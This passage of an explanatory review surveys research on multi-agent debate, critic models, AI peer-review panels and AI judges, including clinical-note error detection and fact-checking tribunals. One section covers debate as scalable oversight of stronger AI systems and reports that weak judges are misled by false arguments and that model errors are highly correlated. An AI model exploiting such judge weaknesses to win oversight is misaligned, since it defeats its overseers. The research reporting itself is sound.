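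Parmar and colleagues propose a condition for when criticism helps. Let *g* be the share of items that are right at first, *c* the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and *r* the chance that the generator fixes an error once the critic has found it. Debate helps if it rescues more wrong items than it spoils right ones:

(1 − *g*) × *c* × *r* > *g* × (1 − *c*).

If 80% of first answers are right and the generator can fix half of the errors the critic flags, a critic that is right 70% of the time leads to 7% of all answers being fixed and 24% being made wrong. With a critic that is right 95% of the time, 9.5% are fixed and 4% are made wrong. The gains and losses are equal when the critic is right 89% of the time. The better the first answers are, the more accurate the critic has to be, which helps explain why debate often makes answers to easy questions worse.

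The condition uses the same *c* for right and wrong answers, but a critic's accuracy on the two can differ widely. The panel that flagged 15 of 100 answers recognised 50% of the wrong answers and 94% of the right ones. Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicted the direction of debate's effect on all nine of their tasks, but they classed the critic's accuracy on each task only as "high" or "low", so this was not a precise test.

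### Wrong terms in clinical notes

An error in a medical note can be a valid medical term, so a spell-checker won't catch it. For example, a note might say "atrial flutter" instead of "atrial fibrillation", which is a different heart rhythm disorder. Two systems use debate to find such substitutions. Both used notes from a collection that researchers had made from medical exam questions by inserting errors, mostly in the diagnosis or treatment.

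*Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate* (Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz, 2025) describes a system built from copies of GPT-4o. One expert agent can look up pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, and another can look up pages on WebMD, a health site for the general public. Each agent argues about the note and then responds to the other's argument. A judge decides whether the note contains an error, but it sees only the arguments, not the note or the websites. Maiga and colleagues limited each argument to 300 words because the judge tended to prefer longer ones, regardless of their content.

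The system was right on 78.8% of 500 notes. A single agent scored 72.6% with the Mayo Clinic's pages, 70.2% with WebMD and 66.0% without sources or worked examples. AutoGen, a general multi-agent framework that Maiga and colleagues adapted to the task, scored 74.6%, and the 4.2-point difference could be due to chance. The task is also hard for people. Two physicians scored 81.3% and 68.9% on notes from the same collection.

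Maiga and colleagues report only accuracy, so the number of errors the system detected is largely unknown. If half of the 500 notes contained an error, the system's 106 wrong verdicts would be consistent with recall from 58% to 100%.

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) requires the two experts to name the wrong term and its correction. If they agree on the verdict and on both terms, they skip the second round. Otherwise, they respond to each other before a judge decides. The judge doesn't see the note either, but it receives passages from both websites, so it can check each expert's claims against the other's source. Fixed rules are then applied to the verdict. One of them changes "error" to "correct" if neither expert has named both a wrong term and a replacement. But if both experts independently flag the note and each names such a pair, the verdict stays "error" even if the judge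 disagrees.

You et al. also tested sources and debate separately. Of the 597 notes, 311 contained an error. The table shows results for GPT-4o with no worked examples in the prompt.

| In % | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with the Mayo Clinic's pages | 58.6 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| One agent with WebMD's pages | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| Debate without sources | 55.3 | 54.4 | 86.8 |
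| Full system | 67.7 | 72.0 | 62.1 |

Debate without sources found the most errors, but only by flagging about 496 of the 597 notes. Random flags would have been right 52% of the time, so its precision of 54% was barely better than chance. The full system was much more precise and still found about as many errors as the single agents. With worked examples, the full system's accuracy rose to 69.1%, while the single agents flagged so few notes that they found less than a third of the errors.

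Neither sources nor debate achieved much alone, so the combination appears to matter. But the full system also had a second website, a judge with its own evidence, and the fixed rules. Those rules mainly remove flags, and the full system's advantage over debate without sources was in precision. Because You and colleagues did not test the rules separately, it's unclear how much of the gain came from each of retrieved evidence, debate and the rules. The earlier study doesn't settle this either, because Maiga and colleagues didn't give one agent both websites or run their debate without sources.

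The single agents also scored 70% to 73% in one study and 57% to 59% in the other, although both studies used the same model and the same two websites. That gap is larger than either system's lead over its own best single agent. The studies used different samples of notes, but they also used different prompts and ways of searching the websites. A developer might therefore gain as much from improving a single agent as from adding a debate.

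An expert's claim is easier to check because it must name the incorrect term. However, the published scores cover only the verdict on each note, so the system gets full credit for flagging a faulty note even if it misidentifies the error.

Errors are also much rarer in real notes than in these tests. With worked examples, the full system found 64% of the errors and flagged 25% of the error-free notes. If 50 of 1,000 notes contained an error, it would find about 32 of them and raise about 240 false alarms, so only 12% of its flags would be right. You et al. see its present role as helping clinicians decide which notes to review.

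### Debating only the first disagreement

Debating agents usually exchange whole solutions, even if they disagree about only one step. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) introduced localized debate, which finds the first step where the solutions conflict and limits the discussion to that step.

One of their examples asks for the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. According to the text supplied with the question, the 2nd Earl's father was the 1st Earl, whose father was Sir Arthur Gore, 2nd Baronet. Three copies of Qwen3-8B find these two facts. One stops there and gives the right answer. The other two continue through Paul Gore to the 1st Baronet, two generations further back, and name him as the grandfather, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

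Localized debate proceeds as follows:

1. The model splits each solution into single claims and looks for the earliest conflict. Here, it is the final conclusion about who the grandfather was.
2. Each agent receives its own reasoning up to that point, along with the competing claims, and defends or changes its position. Both wrong agents change to the 2nd Baronet.
3. The model writes the resolved claim and quotes supporting passages. A check accepts it only if it keeps to the person and relationship in the question and the quotations appear word for word in the text.
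4. The agents solve the question again with the accepted claim as a starting point. They stop if their answers agree, and otherwise look for the next conflict.

If the check rejects a claim, the group falls back on a majority vote. On questions where the check rejected at least one claim, accuracy was 56.0% with the check and 48.4% when the group accepted every claim. So a short, focused debate can still end in a claim that makes the group less accurate than a majority vote.

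Gao and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions that require several linked facts. On average, localized debate scored 1.3 to 6.5 points higher than the best alternative for each model. But the alternatives had smaller compute budgets. The majority vote used three samples and ordinary debate used nine answers, whereas resolving a single conflict in a localized debate takes about eleven model calls, and the agents then solve the question again. The published results don't include a majority vote with the same compute budget as localized debate.

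Some of the repaired answers were not really errors, either. When asked where the Japanese rock band Buck-Tick hail from, two agents answered "Japan", and the debate changed this to "Fujioka, Gunma", the city and prefecture where the band formed. The new answer matched the reference, but "Japan" was also correct.

Localized debate can't find an error that all the agents share, because it looks for errors only where agents disagree. If all three agents had named the 1st Baronet, the procedure would have stopped immediately with a unanimous wrong answer. A shared error can also survive when the final answers differ. For example, all three agents might misidentify the 2nd Earl's father and then disagree about who that man's father was. The first conflict comes after the shared mistake, so the agents would debate the wrong man's parentage. The quotation check might not catch the mistake, because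 it covers only the newly resolved claim.

Collaborative debate has the same weakness, because it accepts any verdict both models agree on. To catch shared errors, a system must also examine unanimous answers, preferably with a different model or new evidence. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but no such program exists for questions about family trees.

The question sets identify the evidence needed for each answer, which researchers could use to check whether the first conflict is also the first wrong step. Gao and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they measured the effect of the repairs but not how accurately the method located errors.

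### Can one agent find its own errors?

Self-correction would take less computation than a debate, but in 2023 Huang and colleagues found that language models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback. In the debate experiment by Du and colleagues that year, self-checks improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

Some later results are more encouraging. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, small models sometimes did much better on maths problems after reconsidering alone, and training encourages reasoning models to check and revise as they go. But a model that answers correctly at the second attempt may have solved the problem again without finding its earlier mistake.

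Parmar and colleagues tested whether an agent could check itself better with tools. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote steps for cleaning a data table, and the score was the share of steps that referred to columns that existed. In some versions, an agent could run code on the data to check the steps.

| Method | Score in % |
| --- | --- |
| One agent | 81.4 |
| One agent that checks its own steps by running code | 80.1 |
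| Debate with a critic that can't run code | 74.3 |
| Debate with a critic that can run code | 81.7 |
| The same, but the generator accepts only objections that cite evidence from the data | 86.7 |

Self-checking with code brought no gain. Parmar and colleagues suggest that a model judges its own work about as accurately as it produces it, so *c* equals *g* in their condition. The agent then rescues a share *g*(1 − *g*)*r* of the items and spoils a share *g*(1 − *g*). Self-checking therefore breaks even only if the agent fixes every error it finds, and otherwise does harm.

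The text-only debate failed because the critic raised problems that did not exist and the generator accepted them. In an analysis of 50 tasks, the generator accepted 95.3% of the critic's comments, and 51.9% of the steps it added during the debate had no basis in the data. When the generator had to ignore objections without specific evidence, it accepted only 60.3% of the comments.

Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, but a separate critic with code scored only 81.7%, about the same as one agent alone. The score improved only when the generator also rejected objections without evidence, a rule that the self-checking agent did not have. A fairer comparison would give the self-checking agent the same rule, and that agent might not need a separate critic.

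## Panels of AI reviewers and judges

Scientific conferences already use several people to find errors in each paper. A few researchers read each submission separately, list its weaknesses and score it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called the area chair decides whether to accept it. AI has started to review papers too. The AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, as King and Worthington (2026) note in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*.

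In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if AI models took over the whole peer-review process. They had up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They then compared the models' reviews and decisions with the recorded human ones.

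### Eight reviewers with similar errors

A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as another person's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, so adding more models after the first few helped little.

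The formula for effective independent voters shows how this can happen. If all reviewers are equally accurate, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 between people and 0.35 between models, eight models are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.35) = 2.3 independent reviewers. People aren't fully independent either, so it takes about 2.7 of them to match the eight models. Even an unlimited number of such models would match only 3.6 people.

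The combined reviews of all eight models also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers named. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

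In a further experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had based its decisions on them.

### When the standard is human judgment

All these results measure agreement with people, who often disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). An AI panel that disagrees with a conference's decision may therefore be right.

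The main measure of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for concerns that only they raised. Similarly, if all eight models lower a paper's score because of a real flaw that the human reviewers overlooked, the comparison counts eight correlated errors. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the models correctly noticing the same flaws.

Another study, CMU Paper Reviewer, avoided this problem by having experts judge each criticism. They found 82% to 86% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated. The models' criticisms were also slightly more significant on average than the top-rated human's. According to the abstract, as reproduced by OpenTrain AI, 26% of the issues were raised only by AI reviewers.

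Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for pairs of human reviewers. If people overlap so little, a second group of human reviewers would also miss many of the weaknesses named by the first. The 33% to 47% that the eight models missed is hard to interpret without knowing what share a second human group would miss.

AI and human reviewers also focus on different parts of a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026), recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, often on fine technical details, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. A model's criticisms can therefore all be correct and still miss an objection to the paper's main idea.

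King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written usually preferred the AI ones, and so did an AI judge (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' results, because one excellent review can be better than any single human review even if seven more like it add little.

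Planted errors offer a firmer standard than human opinion. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), researchers put five wrong numbers into each paper. The scores from Claude Haiku and Sonnet fell by less than the usual gap between two reviews of the same unchanged paper, which was 3.8 to 4.8 points out of 100. The reviews often quoted the wrong numbers, which the study treats as noticing them, but a review can repeat a wrong number in its summary without recognising that it's wrong. Either way, these errors would hardly change the result of a panel that only averages scores.

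### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Wei and colleagues' models all did the same job. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei instead proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The proposal was meant as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. For example, if one debater falsely claims that a long report never mentions a safety test, the other can quote the sentence that does, and the judge can check that sentence without reading the whole report.

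Separating the judge from the debaters also makes it easier to measure the effect of the arguments. When peers debate, each agent both argues and decides, so a better final answer could come from better arguments or from better judgment. With a separate judge, researchers can assign one side a false answer, record the judge's initial assessment, and change the judge while keeping the same debates.

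In two experiments from 2024, the benefit of debate depended heavily on what the judge already knew. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The judges had a lot to gain because they started near chance and the debaters could supply the missing facts.

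In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks on which the debaters had no such advantage, and found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The competitive debates about errors that Chen and colleagues ran in 2025 fit this pattern, since both debaters and the judge could read the text.

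### Human and AI judges in Buenos Aires

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models as judges of the same debates. The team, led from the University of Buenos Aires, wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

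Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence, read the debate, and then chose again. In the control condition, consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned statement, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. The five experiments with people had 507 participants, none of them experts in the topics. About half started with a false general belief about their topic.

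People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, which puts the margin of error on that lead at about 15 points. The evidence that people improved after a debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they needed two debaters to do so.

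The AI judges in the next table answered without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate, % | Accuracy after, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only two AI judges changed significantly. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, and Gemma, a very small model, became less accurate. Every AI judge except Gemma was still far more accurate than people after the debate, although readers could infer from the paper's title that people were the better judges. Most of these models probably knew the facts from training, so true arguments added little and false ones could still mislead them. The results provide little evidence about AI judges on questions they can't answer, which is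 the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind.

Carro and colleagues tried to recreate that situation by instructing the judge models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the prompt instructed the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

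### Juries

The same study tested groups of judges. A majority vote of human judges was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%, up from 45.8%. In groups that also discussed the debate, the discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Carro and colleagues assigned a belief to each judge in their AI juries, making the majority belief true in half of the juries and false in the other half. A majority vote before discussion would therefore be correct about 50% of the time. The experiment can show whether discussion favours the truth or the majority, but not how accurate an ordinary AI jury would be.

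When juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and those in the majority 5.1% of the time. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without the consensus requirement, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%).

In juries of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in juries of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in the mixed juries also had different invented personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain their better results.

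### More roles or a larger model

A debate can help a judge by bringing in new facts or by improving how the judge reads the facts it has. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) isolated the second effect by giving every method the same evidence about 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The evidence for each claim was usually eight short passages, some about that claim and some written for other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

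The method with several roles, which they call a Tribunal, works as follows:

1. An advocate proposes quotations that support or refute the claim, and a challenger looks for counter-evidence.
2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing which side it is supposed to help, and decides what it establishes.
4. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's. It derives a verdict from the accepted quotations, or abstains if there are none.

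All of them were small open models, far behind the current frontier. The table shows results for Qwen 3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote over five readings by the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

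The larger 27B judge did worse because it answered "not enough information" more often, for 151 claims compared with 93 for the smaller 9B judge, though it was right slightly more often when it did decide. One claim named two men whom a court had jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information".

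This result isn't good evidence that larger models are worse fact-checkers. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the judge's prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to save memory and switched off their reasoning. A prompt that told the larger judge how much evidence was enough might have closed the gap.

The Tribunal lost to a single judge mainly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. It also almost never returned "conflicting evidence", the right verdict for 45 claims. It was more useful as a second opinion. When its verdicts overruled the 9B judge's, they corrected 16 mistakes and made 7 right answers wrong, a net gain of nine claims. The vote achieved about the same gain with slightly fewer tokens. Unlike a vote, the Tribunal leaves a record of quotations that a person can check.

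Each role can run on a different model, so the researchers could also test which role mattered. Replacing the advocate and challenger had little effect, but replacing the auditor changed many outcomes. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, regardless of which models proposed the quotations. Researchers can't make this comparison in a debate between peers, because every agent does every job.

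An auditor from another company's model family was no more independent than one from the same family. When the 27B Qwen judge and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims (93%). The rate expected by chance is a third, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports 60% for one large collection of models. The two Qwen judges of different sizes made less similar errors than Qwen and Gemma did, so using models from different developers does not guarantee more independent verdicts.

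### Verdicts without evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the relevant passages and left only those written for other claims. Given only these passages, a careful method should nearly always decline to decide. Most peer debates can't include such a test because the agents answer from what they learned in training, which researchers can't remove.

The 9B judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the 9B Tribunal on 38 and the 27B judge on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers', so the models may have known the answer or found a passage that happened to help. But for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both the advocate and the challenger quoted an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365 as evidence against the claim. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the 9B auditor agreed that it discredited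 the claim, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". With the 27B model as auditor, the Tribunal abstained.
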